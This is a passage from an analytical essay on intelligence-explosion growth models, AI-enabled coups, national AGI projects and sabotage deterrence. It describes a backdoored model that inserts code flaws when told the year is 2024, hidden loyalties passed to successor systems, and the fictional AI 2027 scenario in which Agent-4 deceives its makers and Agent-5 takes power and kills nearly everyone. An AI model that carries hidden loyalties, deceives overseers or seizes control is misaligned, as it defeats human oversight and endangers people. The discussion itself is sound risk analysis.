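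Most research is less rigid than this. A team that is short of good ideas can make up for it to some extent by testing more mediocre ones. If AI does a share $\alpha$ of the tasks, and σ now measures how easily one task replaces another, then in Tadepalli's model the most that unlimited AI labour can multiply research by is

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}.$$

With 90 percent of tasks automated and σ at zero, this gives the tenfold limit. With σ at 0.61, a value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, the limit is about 370-fold. So a few unautomated tasks might matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on σ, which nobody has measured for AI research.

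In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to improve in both capability, meaning the range of research tasks it can do, and efficiency, meaning how much work it does per chip on those tasks. Improvement in one cannot replace improvement in the other, because the tasks left to people limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, while a company that improves only capability has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

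$r$ is measured separately for efficiency, in doublings of AI labour per chip, and for capability, in doublings of the limit in the formula. An explosion requires both values to be above 1.

Tadepalli's $r$ of 1.07 (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) measures efficiency returns. It compares a 2.5-fold yearly rise in efficiency with a 2.4-fold rise in research staff. Capability was harder to estimate, because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which ones AI can do. (Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only totals.) Tadepalli used METR's "time horizon" instead. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes half the time. He reasoned as follows:

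1. The time horizon of the best models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Better software accounts for about 46 percent of this growth, and more compute for the rest.
2. The time that people took over 96 of METR's tasks suggests how research work divides between short tasks and long ones. On that pattern, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.
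3. Setting the software part of this progress against the growth of research staff, with σ at 0.61, gives capability returns of 3.45.

The 95 percent interval for that figure runs from 0.60 to 8.22. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. In 7 percent the reverse happened, and in the remaining 7 percent both were too slow. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent of all simulations.

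The 49 percent figure depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose, and he says explicitly that it is not the probability of an explosion. The central estimate is so close to the threshold that lowering efficiency returns by 6 percent would prevent one. The finding about efficiency is more robust. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24 percent for learning all five other inputs together.

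The capability estimate of 3.45 is less certain than it looks. According to Ord, METR's tasks go up to only 16 hours of human work, so Tadepalli had to assume that the same pattern holds for projects that last months. He also assumed that longer tasks are harder, but choosing which experiment to run next may take a researcher ten minutes and still be harder to automate than a day of programming.

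The model leaves out the chips needed for experiments, so even 49 percent is too high if the frontier-experiments version is right. But the figure could be too low, because the model treats an AI with better research judgement than any person as merely more efficient.

AI's uneven abilities could also produce an acceleration that soon stops, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. If a training run has two stages that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost falls by almost half and then stops falling. Similarly, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham has compared AI researchers to fruit pickers who quickly strip every apple within reach and then have to wait until they are taller. A company in a growth spurt could easily mistake it for the start of an intelligence explosion.

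### Better chips as well as better software

All of these objections apply to an explosion on a fixed stock of chips, but AI can also help design chips, and the money it earns can pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in each field of research makes other fields more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, even if no single loop is strong enough alone. In a simplified version by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the loops add up, so a software loop of 0.7 and economic loops of 0.4 would together pass the threshold of 1.

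Davidson and his co-authors ran a simulation based on recent trends in AI, assuming that AI does all software research but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output in the simulation went to infinity within six years. They found that weak links did not change this result as long as AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough, a condition similar to Tadepalli's condition on capability.

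In this kind of model, most of the growth comes near the end, so a six-year period could still include a hard takeoff, though six years of even progress would be far too slow to count as one. The hardware loop is also the most exposed to delays. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software for research almost immediately, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

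Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson works, published earlier odds in *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* It gave about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone could keep progress accelerating, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they suggest the same trade-off, in which the loops most likely to keep going are also the slowest. A shortage of chips might therefore turn a hard takeoff into a gradual one without preventing an intelligence explosion.

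### The time each round takes

In the research equation, progress is continuous and every improvement immediately feeds back into research. In practice, an AI has to design, train and test its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord asked how this delay affects growth towards a vertical asymptote, where ability would reach infinity on a finite date.

Let $T_n$ be the generation time of round $n$, and let $\Delta A_n$ be the gain in ability from that round. Ord proved that growth has a vertical asymptote if and only if

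$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty.$$

The left-hand condition means that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Otherwise, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, and since each adds a finite amount, ability is still finite then. The right-hand condition means that the total gain grows without limit. Otherwise, ability would stay below some fixed level even after infinitely many rounds.

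In Yudkowsky's 1996 series, each round takes half as long as the one before, and all the rounds together take four years. The series meets both conditions, but the theorem requires much less than a doubling of speed in every round. Even if each round added only one point to the AI's score, the score would pass every finite level before the four years were up.

Now suppose that the first round takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The rounds become arbitrarily short, but not fast enough to keep their total length finite. Ten rounds take 2.9 years, 100 rounds take 5.2 years, and 1,000 rounds take 7.5 years. Infinitely many rounds can't happen by any fixed date, so there is no asymptote, however much each round achieves.

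Growth in this example can still be faster than exponential. If ability doubles in every round, it doubles ten times in the first 2.9 years, 90 times in the next 2.3 years, and 900 times in the 2.3 years after that. Ord concludes that an intelligence explosion would normally look like this once the length of a round is taken into account.

He also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some improvements take seconds, such as changing the instructions and tools a model works with, but these alone would soon run out. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades. Training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues, though developers can improve a model after its main training run or make training more efficient. Nobody knows how far those two methods could go.

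Ord therefore expects an explosion to pass through three phases. Progress first speeds up while AI takes over research and rounds get shorter. It then settles into a very fast exponential once rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off as AI approaches some limit on its ability.

None of this rules out a hard takeoff, which does not require infinite growth. If each round took three months and made AI ten times better by some measure, AI would be 10,000 times better after a year. But only four such rounds fit in a year, so each would have to bring a big improvement for a hard takeoff to happen. If 20 three-month rounds separated AGI from superintelligence, the transition would take five years. Governments would then have time to react to what they saw, provided that companies told them about unreleased systems.

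Adding researchers cannot shorten a round indefinitely, because some experiments depend on the results of earlier ones. The standard equation leaves out this limit, so *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds a cap on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

Better tools for dividing up and combining work, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents, can raise the ceiling. If the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual forecasts hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

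AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies also share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving progressively larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and finding the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Until someone does this, estimates of $r$ cannot show how much a company would gain from millions of AI researchers.

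### Work that AI can check for itself

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Human experts may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers can get around a shortage of data by having a model produce many attempts, using a computer to check which ones work, and training the model on the results. This produces as much training data as the available chips allow. Much of AI research suits this method, because an AI can change a program, run it and see within minutes whether it is faster. A new design for a large model is harder to check, since the only conclusive test may be an expensive training run. For those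 improvements, the supply of chips limits how much data developers can generate.

In biology, an AI that proposes a drug must wait for cells to grow or for patients to recover, and the results may be ambiguous. Questions about politics or business strategy may have no clear test. Ord warns that AI could therefore reach the limit of some measure, such as efficiency, and still do worse than people on tasks nobody knows how to score.

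Researchers disagree about how serious the data shortage is. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They also cite Anson Ho and others, who found that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the data they already have. If so, data need not become a bottleneck. It seems a company can gain only once from filtering bad text out of a training set, but AI could increasingly build new practice problems for itself.

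Chalmers pointed out that an explosion in one ability need not spread to others. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a narrow explosion more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI would rapidly get better at programming, mathematics and improving AI, while its effect on most of the economy would grow at an ordinary pace. The narrow system would not be superintelligent, but it might lead to superintelligence if it discovered how to learn a new subject from very few examples.

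A narrow explosion would still carry risks. An AI can check for itself whether an attack on a computer has worked, so hacking is one of the skills that could improve fastest. One company or government might gain a dangerous military advantage long before its AI was very useful in medicine.

### Which limits would prevent an explosion

The need to run experiments could prevent a software intelligence explosion if it limits progress when AI takes over research. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between compute and researchers were 0.5, and compute made up two thirds of research effort, unlimited AI labour would increase total effort by only half. Efficiency returns below 1 would also prevent an explosion, even with enough chips for experiments. Progress might still jump when automation arrived, but would then slow unless the company obtained more chips.

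The same kinds of limit could instead be loose enough to allow a large speedup. With σ at 0.89, the lowest of Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute estimates, total effort could rise about 30-fold before levelling off. If $\lambda$ is 0.6, that would make progress nearly eight times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. By Whitfill and Wu's definition this would not be an explosion, since growth does not accelerate without end, but people living through it would probably not care about the distinction. An AI that could never do the last 10 percent of research tasks might also speed up research enormously before people became the bottleneck.

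A minimum generation time would allow an explosion to start but would later end its acceleration, leaving very fast, steady growth. Physical limits on chips, limits on how well neural networks can perform, and a lack of data on some subjects would eventually end that growth too, perhaps at different levels for different skills. Whether any of these limits would prevent a hard takeoff depends on how far superintelligence is from AGI. If reaching superintelligence takes only a tenfold rise in research effort, a limit that takes hold at a 30-fold rise would come too late to prevent a hard takeoff.

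## Fears of coups and of war between states, 2024 to 2025

Yudkowsky and Bostrom worried mainly about an AI that nobody could control. In 2024 and 2025, several writers who also took a very fast takeoff seriously began to worry about an AI that does exactly what a president, a general or a chief executive tells it to. One of them was Tom Davidson, who had built the 2023 model of takeoff speeds. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), he discusses the danger of people using AI to seize power.

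### Coups without accomplices

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). So far, anyone who wanted to take over a country has needed many people to help, or at least to stand aside. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024, the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The soldiers mostly held back, and legislators voted his decree down in less than three hours.

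A plot with more accomplices is also more likely to be exposed. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.004 percent. With ten people, it is about 90 percent. This assumes that each person decides independently, which plotters do not. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI could reduce the number of people needed to a few, or even one, including in an established democracy.

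A head of state could replace soldiers, police and officials with AI systems that obey only him. This would remove the check that worked in Moscow and Seoul, where ordinary staff refused orders. Armies and ministries normally take decades to change how they work, which gives legislatures time to decide whom new machines should obey. In a hard takeoff, AI could go from assisting officials to outperforming them within one presidential term, and a leader could argue that efficiency or defence urgently required replacing staff.

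Under one proposal, governments would establish in advance that AI in the armed forces and the civil service should follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, whoever gives the order. It is less clear what such a system should do when the law is in dispute. If two candidates both claim to have won an election and robots guard the capital, the way a company trained the robots may determine who governs. Safety researchers also want AI that people can correct and switch off, so developers would have to train a system to refuse its commander's illegal orders without teaching it to refuse a legitimate shutdown.

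The head of an AI company, or a few engineers, could instead build systems with a hidden loyalty that inspectors and buyers fail to notice. Military robots might pass every test and then take part in a coup after the army had bought thousands of them. In early 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that part of this is possible. They trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

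Recursive self-improvement makes this worse, because a system with a hidden loyalty could pass it on to the successors it helps build. Many human engineers will read the code and training data if they build each generation over a year or two, but if AI builds several generations in a few months, tampering with just one of them might be enough. The paper proposes audits for hidden loyalties, better protection against a company's own insiders, and a rule that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Buying from several suppliers is the most reliable safeguard, because it would still help if the audits failed. But it requires suppliers of roughly equal ability, and a hard takeoff might leave only one.

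The remaining danger is that a small group has sole use of the strongest systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and strategy. Politicians, companies and agencies now restrain one another partly because they can all hire able people. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could run about 20 million AI researchers. Someone who diverted 1 percent of those chips would have 200,000 expert AI strategists and hackers, and people outside the company might not know. The faster AI improves, the more a company's unreleased system will surpass anything its critics can use.

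Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that companies share their best systems with several parties, such as the legislature, the courts and independent evaluators, and keep records of who uses the systems and for what. Wider access gives spies and criminals more chances to steal or misuse a system. Companies could reduce that risk by letting outsiders use the system on secure computers without handing over the model, but this would require safeguards to stop the company from watching or altering what those outsiders do.

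Some readers wondered whether human coups deserve this much attention when an AI might take power for itself. One view was that a successful human coup would at least show that the AI was obedient. A commenter in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* replied that an attempted coup would also make an AI takeover easier, because the plotter would have to trust AI with the means of seizing power and could not easily use people to supervise it. The argument is persuasive if nobody is sure how to make AI reliable. It also means that many safeguards, such as audits and human supervision, protect against both.

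Accepting this proposal would mean revising two ordinary commitments. A company would no longer have exclusive use of its own product, a basic part of private enterprise, and an elected leader could no longer expect the machines that carry out government policy to obey.

### A state-run project

A year earlier, in *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner had drawn a different conclusion from a similar fear. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that hundreds of millions of AGIs would then automate AI research and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated this progress at a 100,000-fold gain or more, which means a doubling about every 22 days.

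*The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, predicts that the United States government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might merge more or less voluntarily rather than be nationalised, and work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, with Congress providing trillions of dollars. The researchers would move to a secure site, and businesses could develop civilian uses later.

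He says he believes in the American private sector and would almost never recommend this for another technology. He gives four main reasons for the exception. Startups cannot keep secrets from Chinese intelligence. They have commercial reasons to hurry through safety problems. Only a government could protect data centres from attack and enforce non-proliferation abroad. A chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so he compares leaving it in private hands to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal.

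The secrecy argument has some support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a policy report, calls it almost certain that China has penetrated every leading American laboratory. It also notes that a congressional commission on China formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, and warns that such a project would not be easy to set up and secure. One objection is that the government may be protecting the wrong thing. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that China would probably not find it hard to copy software that helps a model plan and use tools, since a few engineers at the writer's own startup had built it in a few months. Advanced chips and enormous data centres are much harder to copy. If they are what matters, export controls could protect an American lead without merging the laboratories.

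A president might not need a new law to start a centralized AGI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the executive control the distribution of materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. By taking most of the available compute, the government could in effect ban advanced training outside its own project without nationalising any company. Congress would still have to provide most of the money, which would give it some power over the result.

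Aschenbrenner insists that the government should be in charge "regardless of the Administration". He trusts it because constitutions, courts and professional norms have restrained it for centuries. He points out that the American army could seize power tomorrow but does not, and he cites generals' refusal of illegal orders as one example of restraint. A coup carried out by machines would remove that check. In his chapter on China, he warns that a dictator with a perfectly obedient robot army would no longer need to fear coups or popular revolts. He does not explain why an American president with the same army would be different, apart from citing institutions that such an army might bypass.

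A centralised project therefore makes it less likely that a chief executive will overpower the state, but more likely that a president will overpower everyone else. It would be much easier to defend if Congress, the courts and several agencies could each inspect the project and block its use inside the country. Aschenbrenner mentions checks and balances as a reason to involve Congress, but does not give details.

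He compares the awakening he expects to the sudden response to Covid in March 2020 and to the atomic bomb project, but the second example suggests that the government could act too late. After Einstein's letter to Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months and received only $6,000, and the full effort did not begin until December 1941. If superintelligence followed AGI within a year, a two-year delay would last longer than the whole takeoff. In December 2026, private companies still owned the leading American systems, but the period he gave for the start of the project had not ended.

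In the essay, Aschenbrenner asks for concessions on private enterprise and scientific openness. Researchers would submit to extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave. He defends this as a way to save liberal democracy, which he values for a reason close to Popper's. He says he believes in freedom because he does not know which values are right and wants people to keep finding and correcting their errors.

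### Democracies in the lead

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a more diplomatic proposal in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. He expected powerful AI to resemble a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", though he thought experiments, physical construction and regulation would slow its effects. He feared that authoritarian governments would use AI for propaganda, surveillance and military conquest.

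Amodei proposed an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for chips, improve its AI quickly and delay its adversaries' access. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for supporting its aims. Eventually even its strongest opponents would do better to accept the offer than to compete. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies seemed to have won.

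Aschenbrenner wanted a similar bargain. Once China could see that it would lose, the United States would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for limits on dangerous AI. But Aschenbrenner offers authoritarian governments security at home, whereas Amodei's coalition aims to promote democracy, and a government that expects to lose power under a bargain has much less reason to accept it.

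Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, rejects the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion* as flawed and against the national security interests of the United States, regardless of ethics. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the first country to build one would lose control of it, and winning the race would be no better than losing. Amodei's position depends on democracies gaining enough of a lead to slow down when safety requires it. That plan works better in a gradual takeoff, when falling a few months behind matters less.

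At the time of the Paris AI summit in 2025, Anthropic still held that democratic societies must lead in AI, and it said the world should pay more attention to governing the supply of chips. It later described two possible versions of 2028. In one, tighter export controls have protected America's advantage in compute, and democracies set the rules and have their best chance of engaging China on safety. In the other, Chinese companies exploit loopholes and catch up. Anthropic would profit from restrictions on its foreign competitors, which is a good reason to check its argument carefully but not evidence that the argument is wrong.

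The 2024 proposal focused more on restraining authoritarian states than on restraining the coalition's own companies. By June 2026, Amodei had decided that requiring companies to disclose risks was no longer enough and that powerful AI needed binding regulation like that for cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Under his plan, as described in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), outside assessors would test large models, and governments could block or reverse their release. One of the four dangers the plan lists is automated research that speeds up the other three. Business Chief's *Anthropic CEO and Tech Executives Call for US AI Coalition* reports that, also in June 2026, Amodei and other executives argued for an American-led coalition in a meeting with President Trump at the G7 summit in France, and that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States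 should lead it.

The plan most threatens the commitment to the equal sovereignty of states. A country outside the coalition could keep its laws and borders, but it would get the world's most valuable technology only by supporting the coalition's foreign policy. Free trade would also suffer, since the plan depends on refusing to sell chips and the machines that make them.

### How much a few months are worth

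Everything so far depends on the assumption that a lead in AI would bring a lead in power. Aschenbrenner's best evidence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, but a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one, two or three years in superintelligence could have the same effect.

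This can be checked against his other figures. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal pace. At that pace, a lead of two to three years would equal the 20 to 30 years that separated the two armies in Iraq. A three-month lead would equal about two and a half years, and armies with that small a gap in equipment fight on fairly equal terms.

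Aschenbrenner has a separate argument for the shorter lead. In a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI of roughly human ability from AI far beyond it. Whoever is ahead might not need to build new tanks and aircraft, because superhuman hacking could shut down an enemy's forces and small drones could threaten the enemy's leaders. He introduces these ideas with "perhaps". Such methods would avoid much of the slow industrial work that makes his longer estimate plausible.

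Nuclear weapons are the hardest case. He suggests that better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable even hidden submarines. But a government that attacks a nuclear power needs to succeed almost completely. If the enemy has ten missile submarines and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of disabling each one independently, the chance of disabling all ten is only about 60 percent. A surviving submarine could destroy cities, and the attacker could not rehearse the operation on the real fleet. A superintelligence might find a better method that nobody has thought of, but its rivals would have no way of knowing whether it had.

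That uncertainty is itself dangerous, because a government may attack if it merely believes that a lead will be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes, because rivals would have limited time to disable the leader's data centres before the leader built missile defences or drone armies. He adds that most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China claims, and compares this to finding most of the world's uranium in Berlin in 1960.

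Suppose a government counts permanent domination by a rival as a loss of 100, and a limited war over data centres as a loss of 30. If such an attack would halve the chance of domination, it would appear worthwhile whenever the government puts that chance above 60 percent. If the attack would only delay the rival, and so cut the chance by a tenth, it would never be worthwhile on these figures. The risk of war therefore depends on how well sabotage works as well as on how fast AI improves.

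### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that this incentive could be a source of stability. They reasoned that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain a monopoly on superintelligence, and that if every government knew this, none would try to gain one. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

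A government might escalate from spying and covert damage to a training run, to open cyberattacks, then to attacks on the data centres or the power stations that supply them, and finally to threats of wider hostilities. Governments would announce these steps in advance, build data centres far from cities and eventually accept inspections. The strategy also includes keeping advanced AI and chips away from terrorists, and making more chips at home in case of a war over Taiwan.

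The most important threshold in MAIM is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI carries out AI research with no human researchers. The software feedback loop in the growth models starts at this point. Under MAIM, other countries are therefore entitled to stop a possible hard takeoff.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky helped found, tests the plan against seven conditions for successful deterrence. They concern the threshold for an attack, the credibility of the threat, and whether the threat outweighs what the other side hopes to gain. MIRI finds the threshold the weakest part because AI takes over research gradually, so a government can keep going without ever doing anything that obviously justifies an attack. As Garfinkel points out, self-improvement has no obvious starting date, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants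 to deter it.

Foreign governments would also have trouble seeing what a company was doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing this reliably is harder than the plan assumes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI points out that this reasoning is circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

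Sabotage might also do limited damage, because developers save copies of a model during training and can return to the last good one. The Stuxnet computer worm, probably the best-known act of industrial sabotage, affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it might have reached. MIRI's author had taken part in exercises in which players acting for the United States and China constantly sabotaged each other, which slowed progress but never stopped it. Those exercises are weak evidence, since their results depend on what the organisers assumed, but the point about saved copies is a good one.

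Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these and other critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that missiles could hit large data centres, which are expensive, hot and hard to put underground, and that powerful states could block the supply of AI chips for months or years. They also argue that the exact threshold matters little because deterrence often works with vague ones. American generals, for example, have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested the limit. Most projections put the time from full automation to superintelligence at months to years, which Hendrycks and Khoja consider plenty of time to act.

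The answer about speed is the least convincing. A government would have to discover the recursion, convince its leaders, try milder measures and see whether they worked. Intelligence agencies might manage this in a year. If the recursion took three months, governments would have to attack on early and ambiguous evidence, or wait and accept the result. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that inspections would also help governments enforce earlier thresholds. MIRI goes much further and prefers limits on chip production and large concentrations of compute. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but the limits would stop advanced AI development altogether.

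In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds at all. A missile attack is unmistakable and invites retaliation, while a failed training run may be the result of sabotage or an ordinary fault. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM works by prevention and so does not depend on retaliation. They are right, but this makes the plan less like the long nuclear peace and more like the repeated attacks on Iran's nuclear programme, an example they use themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if companies became good at resisting hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

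Other writers question the premise that states are close to such a choice. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims about military AI and cites more cautious analysts. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a small gap into an enormous one. That depends on the growth models, whose central estimates lie close to the threshold between acceleration and slowdown. But MAIM does not require the prediction to be true, because governments might attack if they believe it.

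*The Manhattan Trap*, a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, uses game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, the paper concludes that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control and would undermine liberal democracy. The argument is strongest against people who favour a race because they expect superintelligence to be decisive. A rival who shared that expectation would have strong reason to attack before superintelligence exists, and there is much less reason to race if the expectation is wrong.

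Accepting MAIM means revising one's commitment to peace and to the sovereignty of states. International law generally forbids a country to bomb another country's commercial buildings because of what their owners might invent. Hendrycks and Khoja think norms will change, and argue that trying to gain total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war. But each government would then judge for itself whether a foreign company's research was an attempt at domination, which would make this justification for war very easy to stretch.

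### Countries without advanced AI

These strategies are mainly about the United States and China. Other countries have some power before a takeoff and might have very little after it, so they would need to act early.

Russia has weak domestic AI but a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that if such a country lost hope of stealing the best models or disrupting rival projects, it might prefer preventive war. An American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Amodei's offer of benefits might, but only if Russia could trust the coalition to keep its word once it no longer had to.

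A few smaller places control something the leaders need. Taiwan makes most of the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. These places could demand a share of the benefits or a say in how others use the technology. Their bargaining power is greatest if a takeoff needs many new chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the leader could complete the takeoff with chips it already owned, so an embargo would come too late.

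Most countries have neither nuclear weapons nor an essential factory. They can host data centres, bargain as a group or join a coalition, as Canada seemed willing to do. Inspection rights and guaranteed access to AI would be worth more to them than a promise of money later, because they could notice a violation while they still had allies able to respond. None of this would protect them against a singleton that ignored its agreements.

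### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, combines all these fears in one story. It is a month-by-month account of two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, and Alexander is the blogger who argued against openness in 2015.

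| Date in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress in algorithms 50 percent faster |
| Mid-2026 | China brings its best researchers and new chips together in one national effort |
| January and February 2027 | Agent-2 roughly triples the pace of progress; Chinese spies steal it |
| March 2027 | OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a superhuman programmer |
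| September 2027 | Agent-4 makes a year of progress every week |
| October 2027 | A whistleblower reveals evidence that Agent-4 cannot be trusted |

AI 2027 includes bottlenecks. In its scenario, the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do as much programming as 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but they make overall progress only about four times faster, because programming is only part of research. Progress speeds up far more when Agent-4 is also better than people at choosing what to study.

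According to a comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, Agent-2 is mostly aligned with what its makers want, Agent-3 is not aligned but does not work against them, and Agent-4 does work against them. By October, the Chinese project is about two months behind. Each week now brings a year of progress at the old pace, so a two-month gap equals nearly nine years, and both pausing and racing look disastrous to the people in charge. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to choose between the two.

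In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's aims. By the end of 2027, Agent-5 is superintelligent. It is so helpful and persuasive that the government gives it more and more authority. The committee loses power to the AIs, while people still believe they are giving the orders. Agent-5 makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which China cannot control either. The two AIs fill the world with robots and factories, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone.

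In the other ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, proves that it has been deceiving its makers, and replaces it with systems whose reasoning people can read. The president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain other companies' compute, so that the country keeps its lead during the pause. Researchers then build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. It helps settle the conflict with China, and the world becomes very rich. But the committee has only a handful of members, whom nobody else can overrule, and elections continue because those members choose to allow them.

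This happier ending is almost exactly the situation that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear. Neither ending is meant as a recommendation. The scenario gives reason to doubt that beating a foreign rival is enough to preserve self-government. It also casts doubt on secrecy, because the public learns about Agent-4 only when someone leaks a memo.

A detailed story is always less probable than any one of its parts. If each of ten steps has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11 percent. Such a story can still help identify which decisions matter. In this one, the outcome depends heavily on whether a few people learn of a problem in time and are willing to give up some of their lead.

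"AI 2027" did not present 2027 as certain. That year was close to the forecasters' most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AGI at publication was 2028, and some of his colleagues expected it later. At the end of 2025 they released a new model that pushed their forecast for the full automation of programming back by several years, to around 2030 or later. In 2026, after coding agents improved faster than they had expected, they moved their estimates part of the way back toward the earlier dates. A later start gives governments more time to prepare, but does not by itself make the takeoff slower.

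### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill, a philosopher known for his work on future generations, and Fin Moorhouse expected AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year, while the AI research effort, counting more chips and better software, has been growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI contributes about as much as people do, the total will grow at close to AI's rate. They think this could happen even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause a software intelligence explosion.

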